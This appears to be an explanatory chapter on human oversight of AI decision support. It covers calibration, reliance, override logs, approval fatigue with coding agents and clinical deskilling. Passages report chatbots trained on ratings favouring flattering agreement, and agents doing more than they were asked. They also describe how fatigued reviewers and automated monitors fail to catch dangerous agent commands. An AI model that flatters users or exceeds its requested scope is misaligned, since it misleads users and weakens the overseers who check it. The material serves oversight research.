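Overriding a bad suggestion does not stop the software from making the same mistake with the next patient. That takes recalibration, which can mean three different repairs. Suppose the software also predicts whether a patient's cancer has spread beyond the prostate, and is wrong more often than it should be. Its developers can correct the percentages it attaches to its predictions, so that "90% sure" means right nine times out of ten. The urologist can change how readily she follows it. The developers can also use her overrides to change the predictions themselves. A hospital can succeed at one of these and fail at the others.

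### Matching confidence to accuracy

A system's stated confidence is calibrated if, for example, it is right 80% of the time when it reports 80%. The usual measure of how far it falls short is the expected calibration error (ECE). Developers group the answers by stated confidence, find the gap between confidence and accuracy in each group, and average the gaps:

ECE = Σ (n_b / N) · |accuracy_b − confidence_b|,

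where n_b is the number of answers in group b and N is the total.

Suppose the software makes a prediction for each of 100 patients. For 60 patients, it displays 95% confidence and is correct for 54, or 90%. For the other 40, it displays 75% confidence and is correct for 26, or 65%. The calibration error is 0.6 × 0.05 + 0.4 × 0.10 = 0.07, so the displayed confidence is off by 7 percentage points on average. The developers can fix this by displaying 90% instead of 95% and 65% instead of 75%, which leaves the predictions unchanged. The fix works only as long as new patients resemble the old ones.

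A low calibration error does not make the confidence useful. In this example the software is right about 80 of the 100 patients, so it could attach 80% to every prediction and have a calibration error of zero. But uniform confidence gives right and wrong answers the same score, as Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) point out in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*. The urologist would not know which 40 patients needed a closer look.

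The Brier score takes account of this by averaging (p − y)², where p is the stated confidence and y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, so lower is better. Stating 80% confidence for every answer scores 0.160. The original software scores 0.151 despite its calibration error, and the corrected version scores 0.145.

Language models vary widely on this measure. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, July 2026) reports results for 15 models on 200 multiple-choice questions, some of which nobody could answer without having been there, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a particular day. Someone who guesses among four options and reports 25% confidence scores 0.1875. Five of the models did worse than that. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview did best, at 0.103, and a volunteer with internet access and one minute per question scored 0.105.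 The researchers conclude that the most accurate model was not the best calibrated, but the top two models' scores are equal to three decimal places, so that comparison shows little. The five lowest-ranked models are better evidence that a model can be fairly accurate and still report misleading confidence.

Training can make a model's stated confidence more accurate overall without helping users tell which answers are wrong. Wang and colleagues found that three open models stated a confidence below 50% for fewer than 5% of their answers. When they rewarded one of these models for accurate confidence, its calibration error fell, but its confidence became no better at separating right answers from wrong ones. A model trained this way learns only from the confidence levels it produces, and this one rarely produced low ones.

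Their remedy is to first teach the model to use the whole confidence scale. The model attempts each training question 50 times. The target confidence for each answer is the average of the model's success rate on that question and a score of 1 if the answer was right or 0 if it was wrong. If the model succeeds in 60% of its attempts, the target is 0.8 for a right answer and 0.3 for a wrong one, and the targets still average 0.6 across all the attempts. With this preparation, the models became better calibrated and better at separating right answers from wrong ones.

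### Matching reliance to reliability

A well-calibrated percentage protects patients only if the doctor acts on it. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, distinguish trust, which is an attitude, from reliance, which is behaviour. Someone may distrust a bank adviser and still decide that following the advice is the best option. To measure reliance, they have people answer once before the advice and once after it, and calculate two rates:

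- **Relative AI reliance** is the share of wrong first judgments that a person corrects after right advice.
- **Relative self-reliance** is the share of right first judgments that a person keeps against wrong advice.

Cases in which the person and the AI agree from the start count towards neither rate. If the urologist and the AI both say that the cancer has spread and she keeps her answer, nobody can tell whether she relied on the AI or on her own judgment.

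Suppose the urologist has a relative AI reliance of 0.9 and a relative self-reliance of 0.3, and never changes her answer when the software agrees with her. The table shows her results with 100 patients, first with good software and then after something such as a faulty update has degraded it.

| | Good software | Degraded software |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 58 | 42 |
| Only the urologist right | 12 | 28 |
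| Only the software right | 22 | 18 |
| Both wrong | 8 | 12 |
| Urologist alone | 70 | 70 |
| Software alone | 80 | 60 |
| Together | 81.4 | 66.6 |

With the good software, the urologist and the software together are right in 58 + 0.3 × 12 + 0.9 × 22 = 81.4 cases. This is better than either alone, which is Schemmer and colleagues' criterion for appropriate reliance when performance is the goal. With the degraded software, the same habits lead to the right answer in only 42 + 0.3 × 28 + 0.9 × 18 = 66.6 cases. The urologist is as skilled as before, but she would now do better without the software, because relying on it corrects 16.2 of her mistakes and makes her abandon 19.6 right answers.

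If she were more cautious, with a relative AI reliance of 0.6 and a relative self-reliance of 0.7, she would score 79.6 with the good software, a loss of 1.8 points, and 72.4 with the degraded software, a gain of 5.8. Permanent caution would therefore raise her average score only if the software were degraded more than about 24% of the time. She would do much better to notice the malfunction and change her habits then.

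People who rarely change their answers can also seem good at spotting wrong advice. Schemmer and colleagues asked 200 people to judge whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake, and chose the reviews so that half of the AI's advice was wrong. When the AI gave no explanations, people whose first answer was wrong switched to correct advice 29.6% of the time (relative AI reliance). People whose first answer was right kept it against wrong advice 71.9% of the time (relative self-reliance). The researchers took this second figure as a sign that people could recognise wrong advice, but it means people switched to wrong advice 28.1% of the time, almost as often as they switched to correct advice.

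*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of how researchers measure reliance, bases its definition of appropriate reliance on telling right advice from wrong. By that definition, this group showed hardly any. A second group, who saw which words had influenced the AI, switched in 38.9% of cases when the advice was right and 30.6% when it was wrong. This suggests they could tell the difference to some extent, though the rise in relative AI reliance was only borderline significant. A later experiment, *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), found that explanations raised appropriate reliance by 2 to 4 percentage points, but did not find that they helped people distinguish good advice from bad. Participants correctly overrode wrong advice in 40.0% of cases without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference that was not significant.

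### An AI that gets worse

In *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics* (*npj Digital Medicine*, November 2026), Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues tested whether doctors notice when a system degrades. The researchers call the trial's 48 participants physicians, although 18 were final-year medical students. Each participant classified 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal with help from an AI. Participants read that the AI had been right in 96% of cases.

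In fact the researchers had edited the recommendations so that they were right for 90% of the first ten sounds, 60% of the next ten, 50% of the third ten and none of the last ten. They also paired each of the last ten sounds with the picture of a different recording, as an extra clue that something was wrong. Half the participants saw the recommendation before they answered. The other half had to give their own answer first, a form of cognitive forcing, and could then revise it.

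Average accuracy fell from 81% in the first block to 58% in the last. Among those who answered first, unaided accuracy did not fall significantly, so harder sounds or tiredness probably don't explain the drop. In the first block, participants with the AI's help did worse than the AI. From the second block on, they did better than the AI but worse than unaided participants. Schlicker and colleagues suggest that oversight could count as successful if people with the AI do better than the AI alone, or at least no worse than people alone. Their participants did not meet the first standard when the AI was good, or the second when it was bad.

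Every recommendation in the last block was wrong and only two answers were possible, so accuracy equals the share of wrong recommendations that people rejected. Participants who saw the AI's answer first rejected 65%, compared with 52% for those who committed to their own answer before seeing the AI's. The researchers had expected the second group to do better. With 24 people in each group, a gap of this size in a single block could be chance (a simple t-test gives p ≈ 0.09). The trial is stronger evidence that cognitive forcing did not help than that it did harm.

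Only six of the 48 participants mentioned afterwards, without prompting, that the AI had become less reliable. When the researchers asked directly about changes in the system, 18 said they had noticed lower reliability. Trust in the AI fell only from 3.40 to 3.03 on a five-point scale. Among participants who answered first, confidence in their own unaided answers also fell, and it fell sooner than their trust in the AI. Those answers were about as accurate as before, so this loss of confidence was unwarranted.

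This was not foolish of them. Suppose a physician is right 75% of the time on her own, believes the AI is right 96% of the time, and assumes that their errors are independent. When they disagree, the odds that the AI is right are

(0.96 × 0.25) / (0.04 × 0.75) = 8 to 1.

In any single disagreement, the AI's promised accuracy makes it seem more likely to be right, so she can detect the malfunction only from how often they disagree. If the AI were as accurate as promised, they would disagree on about 27% of recordings. If it is always wrong, they disagree whenever she is right, which is 75% of the time. A tally on the screen would make the difference obvious after ten or twenty recordings, but without one she has to keep count in her head while judging one recording at a time.

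A hospital could count how often doctors' first answers differ from the software's, provided that doctors record them. This is a reason to ask for first answers even if doing so does not improve the final decisions. In the prostate example, when the software degrades, the number of first answers that differ from the software's rises from 34 to 46 per 100 patients, while the number of overrides rises only from about 6 to 10. Schlicker and colleagues likewise think hospitals and developers are better placed to detect malfunctions than doctors under time pressure, because they can track shifts across many patients.

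In the trial, the AI became less reliable within a single session, far faster than most real systems would, and participants could not examine the patient or see other test results. Everyone went through the blocks in the same order, and no group worked with an AI that stayed reliable. The trial therefore shows that most people can miss a steep decline, but not how often people miss slower ones.

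Designers might instead have the system manage trust. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) hypothesizes that showing supporting explanations when a user's trust is low will reduce wrongly rejected advice without equally increasing wrongly accepted advice. This could help when the distrust is mistaken. But a system that does not detect its own malfunction would also show these explanations when the distrust is justified, weakening the small correction that participants in the heart-sound trial made.

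### Advice that people can adjust

Some people make the opposite mistake and abandon a useful system after seeing it err, which is called algorithm aversion. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2016), in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, found that giving people a little control over the system's output reduces it. They asked 288 people to predict the percentile ranks of American students in a maths test, with a bonus for accuracy. Participants could use a statistical model, which they knew was off by 17.5 percentiles on average. The model was chosen by 32% of participants who had to accept its forecasts unchanged, compared with 76% of those who could adjust each forecast by up to 10 percentiles.

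A second experiment with 816 people varied how far they could adjust the model's forecasts. Among those who could not adjust them, 47% chose to use the model, compared with 71%, 71% and 68% of those who could adjust each forecast by up to 10, 5 or 2 percentiles. In both experiments, people who could adjust the forecasts also made smaller errors than those who could not, mainly because more of them used the model.

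Sele and Chugunova (2024), in *Putting a human in the loop*, used the same task with 292 participants in Switzerland and found that adjustment made the results less accurate. Participants chose between the model's estimates and another person's, which were about equally accurate. Some had to submit the chosen estimate as it was, while others could change it. The option to change it raised the share of choices for the model from 66% to 73% and the average error from 17.4 to 18.0 percentiles, although participants who could adjust were more confident.

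The two results are compatible because the studies made different comparisons. Dietvorst and colleagues compared adjustable advice with a choice in which many people ignored the model and relied on their own, less accurate forecasts. Sele and Chugunova compared it with full delegation, in which nobody could make a good estimate worse. Letting urologists adjust the software's estimates may well improve accuracy if they would otherwise ignore the software, but it may reduce accuracy slightly if they would otherwise follow good software exactly. In Sele and Chugunova's experiment, the loss was about 3% of the average error.

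Sele and Chugunova were more concerned that people failed to catch the worst estimates. Participants adjusted 64% of the estimates with smaller errors but only 60% of those with errors of at least 26 percentiles, and they made smaller changes to the worst ones they adjusted. They may have missed these errors even while paying attention, because they saw the same nine facts about each student that the model used, and facts that misled the model probably misled them too. A urologist who has read the family doctor's letter has information the software lacks, so her adjustments are more likely to help.

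The experiments also suggest that a vendor could increase acceptance of a model by letting users make small adjustments to its output. People who could move a forecast by only 2 percentiles chose the model almost as often as those who could move it by 10. A slider that lets a urologist change a risk estimate from 40% to 42% might make her more willing to use the software, while leaving nearly all the effective authority with whoever set the estimate.

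### What override logs leave out

When a urologist rejects a suggestion, the software can record what it proposed, what she did instead and how the patient fared. Developers can use these records to retrain it. *Learning from Disagreement* (Singh, Gupta and colleagues at the health company Altitude, 2026) compares an override to a person's choice between two chatbot answers, which developers use to train chatbots. According to research the paper cites, doctors override between 46% and 96% of medication alerts, so there is plenty of data.

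Doctors make many of these overrides because they want more information first, not because they disagree with the alert. *User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert* examined an alert about high blood pressure in patients with kidney disease. It appeared 1,243 times, and doctors overrode it 742 times. In 650 of those cases, the doctor's stated reason was a plan to repeat the measurement, review the chart or talk to the patient. Counting all 742 overrides as rejections of the recommended treatment would therefore mislead developers.

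Singh and colleagues therefore sort overrides by cause. Applied to the prostate software, their scheme would look like this:

| Cause of the override | Example | What should change |
|---|---|---|
| Context | The urologist has read the family doctor's letter | The information the software receives |
| Judgment | She has the same information and disagrees | The ranking |
| Workflow | She agrees but has no time to arrange it today | Nothing |
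| Protocol | The hospital requires a second opinion first | The software's record of local rules |
| Capability | She has never implanted radioactive seeds | The support she receives |

The last row matters because careless retraining can remove good options. In an example from Singh and colleagues, an AI recommends a heart drug that guidelines support, but 35 of 50 primary care doctors override it because they are unsure how to start patients on it. A system that learns from the raw count of overrides stops recommending the drug, which they call suppression bias. Acceptances can also mislead. If a doctor accepts 95% of recommendations, any one acceptance is little evidence that the recommendation was good. Fear of liability could add to such acceptances. *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy* (Bettelheim, 2026) reports research which found that these doctors could be at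 greater risk of losing a malpractice suit.

Their solution is to give more weight to doctors who are skilled in the area concerned. The probability that a doctor prefers an alternative a′ to the recommendation r is

P = σ(β · [R(a′) − R(r)]), with β = β₀ + β₁κ,

where R is the true value of an option, κ is the doctor's skill on a scale from 0 to 1, and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. Suppose β is 3 for an expert and 0.5 for a beginner, and the alternative is either one unit better than the recommendation or one unit worse. An expert's override multiplies the odds that it is better by e³, or about 20. A beginner's multiplies them by only about 1.6.

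Nobody observes κ or the cause of an override directly, so the system has to infer both, largely from patterns in the same log. A doctor who often disagrees for good reasons might look unskilled, and the system would then discount the corrections it needs. Data on patient outcomes can reduce this risk. Singh and colleagues developed the framework while working on a live system and are still testing its predictions.

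Even perfectly sorted overrides cover only the errors that someone noticed. With the degraded software in the earlier example, the urologist overrides 10.2 suggestions per 100 patients. Of these, 8.4 are right and 1.8 replace a right answer with a wrong one. The software is wrong for 40 of the 100 patients, so the log records the other 31.6 errors as acceptances. Counting overrides as errors would put the error rate at about 10% instead of 40%. With the good software, she overrides only 5.8 suggestions, but 2.2 of those overrides are mistakes, so nearly two in five would train the software on a wrong answer.

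Retraining can then use decisions that the software itself influenced. Suppose urologists working unaided would choose surgery for 55 of 100 similar patients. Software that always suggests the more common choice would suggest surgery for all 100. If the urologists follow the software in 80% of cases and otherwise choose as before, surgery's share in the next round of training data is 0.8 × 100% + 0.2 × 55% = 91%. Most of this apparently strong evidence for surgery comes from the software's own suggestions. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) describes several feedback loops of this kind, including self-fulfilling ones.

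*Data Feedback Loops* (2022) found that retraining on such data can make a model both more useful and more biased. Bias increased less when the model's outputs matched the proportions in its data instead of always giving the most common answer. In the example, software that suggested surgery for 55 patients and surveillance for 45 would keep surgery's share at 55%. A hospital should not assign treatments this way just to limit bias in its data, but it can train on the judgments doctors recorded before seeing a suggestion.

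When chatbot users reject a suggestion, they rarely record what they did instead, so developers often learn from ratings, which can reward flattery. Suppose users are mistaken in 20 conversations, and they click thumbs up 90% of the time if the chatbot agrees with them and 60% if it corrects them. The chatbot would get 18 thumbs up for agreeing in all 20 conversations, but only 12 for correcting the users. Training on ratings alone would then favour agreement, and the ratings would improve as the advice got worse. These numbers are invented, but Claude's users did give above-average ratings to conversations that could distort their judgment.

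The best protection is to check a random sample of the suggestions that people accepted. In the prostate example, about 17% of accepted predictions are wrong with the good software and 35% with the degraded software, so a few hundred checks would reveal the change. Each check requires the right answer, which can be hard to establish. A pathologist can examine the prostate after surgery to see whether the cancer had spread, but patients on surveillance have not had theirs removed. A sample taken only from surgical patients might therefore miss errors that are common among patients on surveillance.

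A small set of trusted judgments can also help check a large set of doubtful ones. *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions* (2025) uses a method that estimates how each piece of feedback affects a model's results on a trusted set. In one simulation, the researchers used 432 comparisons by a trusted labeller to examine 8,218 by another labeller, whose preferences matched the first's only 73% of the time. A hospital could similarly use a panel's verdicts on a few hundred cases to look for misleading overrides.

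Sometimes a sound suggestion appears at the wrong time. *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts* describes a prompt to check a new patient's medicines, which appears if a physician opens the form before the pharmacist has finished with it. The hospital needs to change when the alert appears, and retraining would not help. Leaving the problem uncorrected does more than annoy clinicians. *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* warns that overriding false alarms can become a habit, so that clinicians also dismiss alerts that could prevent harm.

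### Correcting what the system infers about its user

A system that learns from overrides also builds a model of the person who makes them. Singh and colleagues' framework would estimate each doctor's skill in each clinical area and update the estimate over time. Other systems might infer how much a user trusts them or what a patient wants. Suppose a patient asks for the earliest possible operation date only because he has to arrange care for his wife, and an assistant that reads his messages infers that he wants surgery. If the assistant keeps that inference in a hidden profile, it will rank surgery first at every appointment, even if the urologist overrides the ranking each time.

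To correct the cause of an error, the patient has to be able to see the inference and what it was based on. He can answer "You seem to prefer surgery, because you asked about dates in March", but not a preference score of 0.8. The correction also has to reach everything that depends on the inference. Deleting the sentence changes only the display if the ranking keeps the weights that the assistant derived from it.

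A mistaken estimate of someone's skill can be self-fulfilling. Suppose the software wrongly estimates that a young urologist can't manage patients on surveillance, and stops suggesting surveillance to her. She then gets less practice, and a year later her record seems to confirm the estimate. If she can see the estimate, she can explain that she overrode the early suggestions because her clinic had no appointments for the follow-up tests. But she might also overrate herself, so the hospital should not simply let her raise the score herself. It could test her on simulated cases and correct whichever estimate is wrong, hers or the software's.

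Preferences need a different rule, because no test can show that the patient is mistaken about how much he minds incontinence. The assistant may ask whether he has changed his mind or point out that his answers conflict, but his correction should replace its inference. If he does not yet know what he prefers, the profile should record the question as open so that the software does not guess from his messages.

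## Can people keep checking as suggestions multiply?

All of these corrections take people's time. An AI agent that handles a clinic's bookings, letters and test orders as well as its rankings might send the urologist 200 proposals a day. Reviewing that many can wear out her attention, and years of working with the software may weaken the skills she needs to check its proposals.

### Why attention runs out

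People who have to approve many requests in a row gradually stop reading them. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls this approval fatigue and describes it among users of the company's coding agent, which used to ask permission before running commands or changing files. Most requests are harmless, so approving one unread is nearly always fine, and reviewers seldom learn about the mistakes they let through.

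Rare errors are especially hard to watch for. In the 1940s the psychologist Norman Mackworth had people watch a moving pointer for occasional double jumps, and they missed more of them after the first half hour. More accurate software makes errors rarer. Suppose an update cuts the wrong proposals from 4 a day to 2, but the urologist now catches 20% of them instead of 50%. She misses 1.6 errors a day, down from 2, but she would miss only 1 if she had stayed as alert as before.

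Doctors who examine the bowel with a camera may tire of AI alerts in a similar way. *Computer-aided colonoscopy alert fatigue and its effect on adenoma detection*, a conference abstract from Montreal, covers 1,700 colonoscopies, about half of them done with software that marks possible growths on the screen. With the software, doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 49.9% of the day's first three patients but only 39.9% of later ones. Without it, the rates were 39.4% and 40.9%, so the software showed no benefit after the third patient. General tiredness probably does not explain the drop, because it should have affected the unassisted examinations too, but the later patients in the two groups may have differed.

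Asking people to check more suggestions can make oversight worse if their attention is limited. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) compares two systems, one that refers five actions a day to a person and one that refers 500. The second can be less safe, even though it looks more cautious, because its reviewer may be approving automatically by the three-hundredth request.

### Which checks are worth making

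A check is worth making when

p × d × L > c,

where p is the probability that the suggestion is wrong, d is the chance that the reviewer detects the error, L is the loss she would then avoid, and c is the cost of checking.

Suppose that 4 of the 200 proposals the urologist receives each day are wrong. Forty of the 200 are irreversible, such as emails to patients, and these include two of the errors. She has 100 minutes for checking. She could spend 30 seconds on every proposal and catch half of the errors, or spend two and a half minutes on each irreversible one and catch 90% of the errors among those.

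| | All 200 proposals | Only the 40 irreversible ones |
|---|---|---|
| Time per proposal | 30 seconds | 2.5 minutes |
| Irreversible errors caught, of 2 | 1 | 1.8 |
| Reversible errors caught, of 2 | 1 | 0 |

The second plan catches slightly fewer errors in total: 0.8 more irreversible errors but one fewer reversible error. It is therefore better if an irreversible error does more than 1.25 times as much harm as a reversible one. The 90% is an assumption, but if irreversible errors are ten times as harmful, the longer look is worthwhile as long as it catches more than 55% of them.

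The rule also shows how long to check a proposal, if all losses are measured in minutes of the urologist's time. Among irreversible proposals, 5% are wrong. A 30-second check catches 50% of these errors, so it is worthwhile if the loss from an error exceeds 20 minutes. Checking for another two minutes raises detection only to 90%, so the extra time is worthwhile if the loss exceeds 100 minutes. Among reversible proposals, 1.25% are wrong, so a 30-second check is worthwhile if the loss exceeds 80 minutes. The loss from an email that wrongly announces an operation easily exceeds 100 minutes, while the loss from a blood test booked for the wrong week may well be less than 80.

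A reversible error does little harm only if someone notices it and undoes it, and under the second plan nobody looks at the other 160 proposals. Checking 20 of them at random each day would take ten minutes. These checks would rarely catch an error on any given day, but over some months they would show whether errors had become more common.

Somebody also has to sort the proposals correctly, and Waghmare and Sufi's reviewer often rated a tool's reversibility differently from their register. If one of the two irreversible errors is missorted into the 160 unread proposals, the urologist will catch an average of only 0.9 irreversible errors, slightly fewer than if she had read everything quickly.

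### What users of coding agents do

Programmers were the first large group to supervise AI agents every day. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that people who were new to Claude Code let it act without any approvals in about 20% of sessions. Among users with around 750 sessions, this rose to over 40%. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for newer users. (A turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it stops.)

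Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy, from approving each step to intervening when something goes wrong. That is plausible, but part of the rise in interruptions may occur because users who have turned approvals off can no longer stop the agent by refusing a step, so they have to interrupt it. Interruptions also aren't always a form of oversight. In 32% of cases, users wanted to supply missing technical context or corrections, and in 17% the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much.

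The same research estimated that 0.8% of agents' actions through Anthropic's programming interface were irreversible. At that rate, one or two of every 200 actions would deserve a careful look, which a person could easily manage if the system identified them reliably. Claude classified the actions, and for privacy reasons the researchers couldn't inspect the underlying data.

By August 2026, Anthropic had decided to stop relying on step-by-step approval. Its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97% of permission requests but rejected 39% of the agent's plans. The contrast suggests that people pay more attention to a plan than to its individual steps, although a careful reviewer would also approve far more commands than plans, because most single commands are routine and people often reject a plan because they want something different.

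Better evidence comes from an experiment in which Anthropic had a research vendor hire 1,053 testers to work in a test environment. Partway through each session, one request showed a clearly dangerous command, which would not actually run. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

Fatigue explains only part of the problem, because even fresh testers missed five out of six dangerous commands. They had no code of their own to lose, which probably made them less careful than programmers at work. Still, the decline suggests that fewer requests could help. Suppose a reviewer catches 17% of dangerous commands in her first 50 requests and 5% afterwards. If the dangerous commands are spread evenly over 200 requests, she catches 8% of them. If the system sends her only 40 requests, including all the dangerous ones,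 she catches 17% with the same effort.

An automated check by another AI system blocked 937 (89%) of the same commands. It stopped 800 that the testers had approved, and the testers stopped six that it had let through. Also requiring human approval of every command would therefore have raised the share blocked by only about half a percentage point. Anthropic was using its own data to defend a product decision, and it doesn't report how many safe commands the check blocked in this test. It still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems.

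Records from outside the company also suggest that scrutiny declines with practice. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) followed 400 people through 11,429 reviews of code that AI agents had written. As reviewers gained experience, their approval rate rose by 14.5 percentage points and they wrote 22% fewer comments on specific lines. They might have learned that the code was good, though newer AI models don't easily explain the rise, because it followed each reviewer's experience and not the calendar. The approval rate for human-written code fell in the same projects. The typical size of the AI agents' changes stayed the same, but size is only a rough measure of how hard code is to review.

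Many users respond to frequent approval requests by turning them off. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 incident reports and found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases the user had allowed all actions in advance, and in 31 the request didn't make clear what the action would do to the user's files. These reports can't show how often such incidents happen, because nobody counted the sessions that went well.

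Developers of agents should therefore be careful about what they infer from approvals. According to *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, repeated approval may reflect habit, fatigue or pressure to deliver rather than growing trust. Participants also described agents that stayed within their permissions but did more than anyone had asked. When an agent asks permission to change a file, a busy user can approve without considering whether the task requires the change. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) points out that programmers check both the code an agent writes and the actions it takes, and that little is known about whether people who are careful with one are careful with the other.

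### Checking as a job

Reducing the number of checks doesn't necessarily make the remaining ones interesting. In *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work*, Faas, Dargasz and colleagues (2026) spent three months following eight university tutors who oversaw an AI assistant that helped 159 students with statistics exercises. Each tutor had to read at least five conversations a week and comment on the assistant's behavior.

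Five conversations a week is a small load, and the tutors found it manageable, but they called the work boring, tedious and "like a chore". Their main complaint was that they didn't know whether their comments changed anything. The comments had no effect for the first two months, because the lecturer wanted to be sure of their quality before changing the assistant that students used. One tutor said the task was "time-consuming for the wrong reasons", since tutors are there to help students.

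After two months the researchers changed the interface so that tutors could choose which conversations to review, save some for later, share them with colleagues, write to students and receive comments on their own feedback. The researchers also revised the assistant's instructions once, in line with what the tutors had written. Choosing conversations made the work more stimulating, and sharing them created a sense of community. Seven of the eight tutors reported a greater sense of mastery. But they remained unsure whether their interventions mattered, and Faas and colleagues conclude that no interface can make up for corrections that don't visibly reach the system and the people it affects.

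With eight tutors and no comparison group, the study can't separate the effect of the new features from that of the approaching exams. It also examined how the tutors experienced the work, not how many errors they caught. Still, its main lesson for the hospital is that someone should tell the urologist if her corrections lead the developers to fix a ranking, which would take fairly little effort.

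### Losing the skill to check

Deskilling is the loss of the ability to do or judge a task unaided after long use of automated help. Rest can't reverse it, though it can restore a tired reviewer's attention. Deskilling would reduce d in the rule above, and the loss might go unnoticed while the software was working well.

The best-known evidence comes from four Polish centres that introduced AI for colonoscopy at the end of 2021. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied how doctors who regularly used the AI performed when it was off. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, reports that 19 experienced doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of patients (226 of 795) in the three months before the AI arrived. In the three months afterwards, they found one in 22.4%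 of the patients they examined without AI (145 of 648), a difference of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

The study was observational, and the review notes that changes over time, a different mix of patients or the season could also explain the fall. According to The Hospitalist, a medical news outlet, chance determined which patients got the AI once the centres had it. This means doctors didn't reserve it for patients who seemed more likely to have adenomas, but it doesn't make the patients examined before the AI arrived comparable to those examined afterwards.

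The cause might be something other than lost skill. Scientific American quotes the researchers' suggestion that constant exposure to AI makes doctors "less motivated, less focused, and less responsible" when they work without it. A doctor who had only got used to waiting for an alert might recover quickly once the alerts stopped for good.

A Norwegian trial, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), tested roughly that. It followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, and then without it again. Yuichi Mori also worked on the Polish study. The table shows the share of examinations in which the doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres.

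| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The AI helped the less experienced doctors while they had it. After adjusting for differences between patients, the researchers found no significant difference between either group's performance at the start and afterwards. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that deskilling may be temporary, since the Polish doctors were still using AI for their other patients while the Norwegian doctors had stopped.

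The two results conflict less than they seem to. In the Norwegian study, experienced doctors' estimated odds of finding a polyp after AI were 0.93 times their odds before it (confidence interval 0.76 to 1.12). The Polish estimate for adenomas was 0.69 (0.53 to 0.89). A modest lasting loss would fit both, although the studies measured different things. The experienced Norwegian doctors also found no more polyps with AI than without it. If they gave it little attention, they had little opportunity to become dependent on it. Three of the less experienced doctors performed 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase.

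Other evidence agrees with the Norwegian trial. Pedersen and colleagues describe a three-year study by Okumura and colleagues in which detection without AI did not decline, although doctors may have improved for other reasons. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) compared six doctors and reported that those who had trained with AI did better in later colonoscopies. But *Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Colonoscopy Improves Adenoma Detection by Trainee and Less-Experienced Endoscopists*, an analysis of five randomised trials, lists the effect of such training on later unaided work as the priority question for research. Deskilling in colonoscopy is therefore not yet established, but hospitals should test for it.

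### Does oversight degrade the overseer?

In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue that these problems result from how developers build agents and how organisations use them. Their thesis is that "oversight degrades the overseer".

According to this argument, a user who wants an agent to finish a task must also authorise its steps, judge their accuracy and foresee their consequences. To do this properly, she must keep track of the agent's goal, plan and actions so far, while it produces text faster than she can read. She therefore falls back on shortcuts, such as trusting a fluent summary. Meanwhile, the agent does the work that used to keep her in practice. In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge called this an irony of automation, because the more a machine does, the less prepared its operator is for the rare moments when she has to take over.

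Mitchell and colleagues also describe a feedback loop. Developers often treat a user's approval as a sign that the agent did well. If tired users approve plans that sound confident and are easy to skim, training on their approvals will produce more such plans, which encourage users to check even less.

The thesis combines fatigue, which a break can cure, with loss of skill, which takes practice to reverse. The evidence for fatigue among users of agents is fairly strong. For loss of skill, Mitchell and colleagues rely on research into other kinds of automation, early brain measurements of people writing essays with AI, and users' own accounts. The colonoscopy results are mixed, so the claim about loss of skill is still more a reasonable worry than a finding.

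They suggest remedies for both the developers of agents and the organisations that use them. Developers can have people record a view before they see the agent's, and ask them at important moments what evidence would change their minds. They can leave routine checks to machines and let an agent finish a unit of work before a person reviews all the changes together. Organisations can schedule breaks, rotate staff and have people regularly do the task without AI. They should choose overseers who know the subject and gain nothing from approving, and should drop targets that reward volume.

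Planted errors are among the most useful of these remedies because they measure d directly. They may also keep the reviewer more alert by making errors more common. If the hospital adds six harmless test errors to the urologist's 200 proposals, about one in twenty will be wrong instead of one in fifty. Judging her by them would take time, though, because even if she catches 12 of 20 planted errors, her true rate could be anywhere between about 40% and 80%.

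Mitchell and colleagues warn that monitoring overseers is also workplace surveillance, and that a measure can stop being informative once people have to meet it. A hospital that rewards long reviews may get slower reviews that are no more careful. Some of the other remedies may help less than Mitchell and colleagues hope. In the heart-sound trial, answering first did not help participants reject wrong advice. In the experiment on agents' plans, asking questions about assumptions had no clear benefit over asking none.

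Mitchell and colleagues consider the objection that people will adapt to agents as they adapted to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns pages for a person to judge, whereas an agent asks the person to authorise actions in the middle of a plan. They argue that better explanations won't solve the problem because explanations help only someone with the attention to read them. They answer the claim that well-aligned AI will make oversight unnecessary by arguing that nobody has demonstrated such systems and that current rules require oversight anyway.

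### Decisions for the AI alone or the person alone

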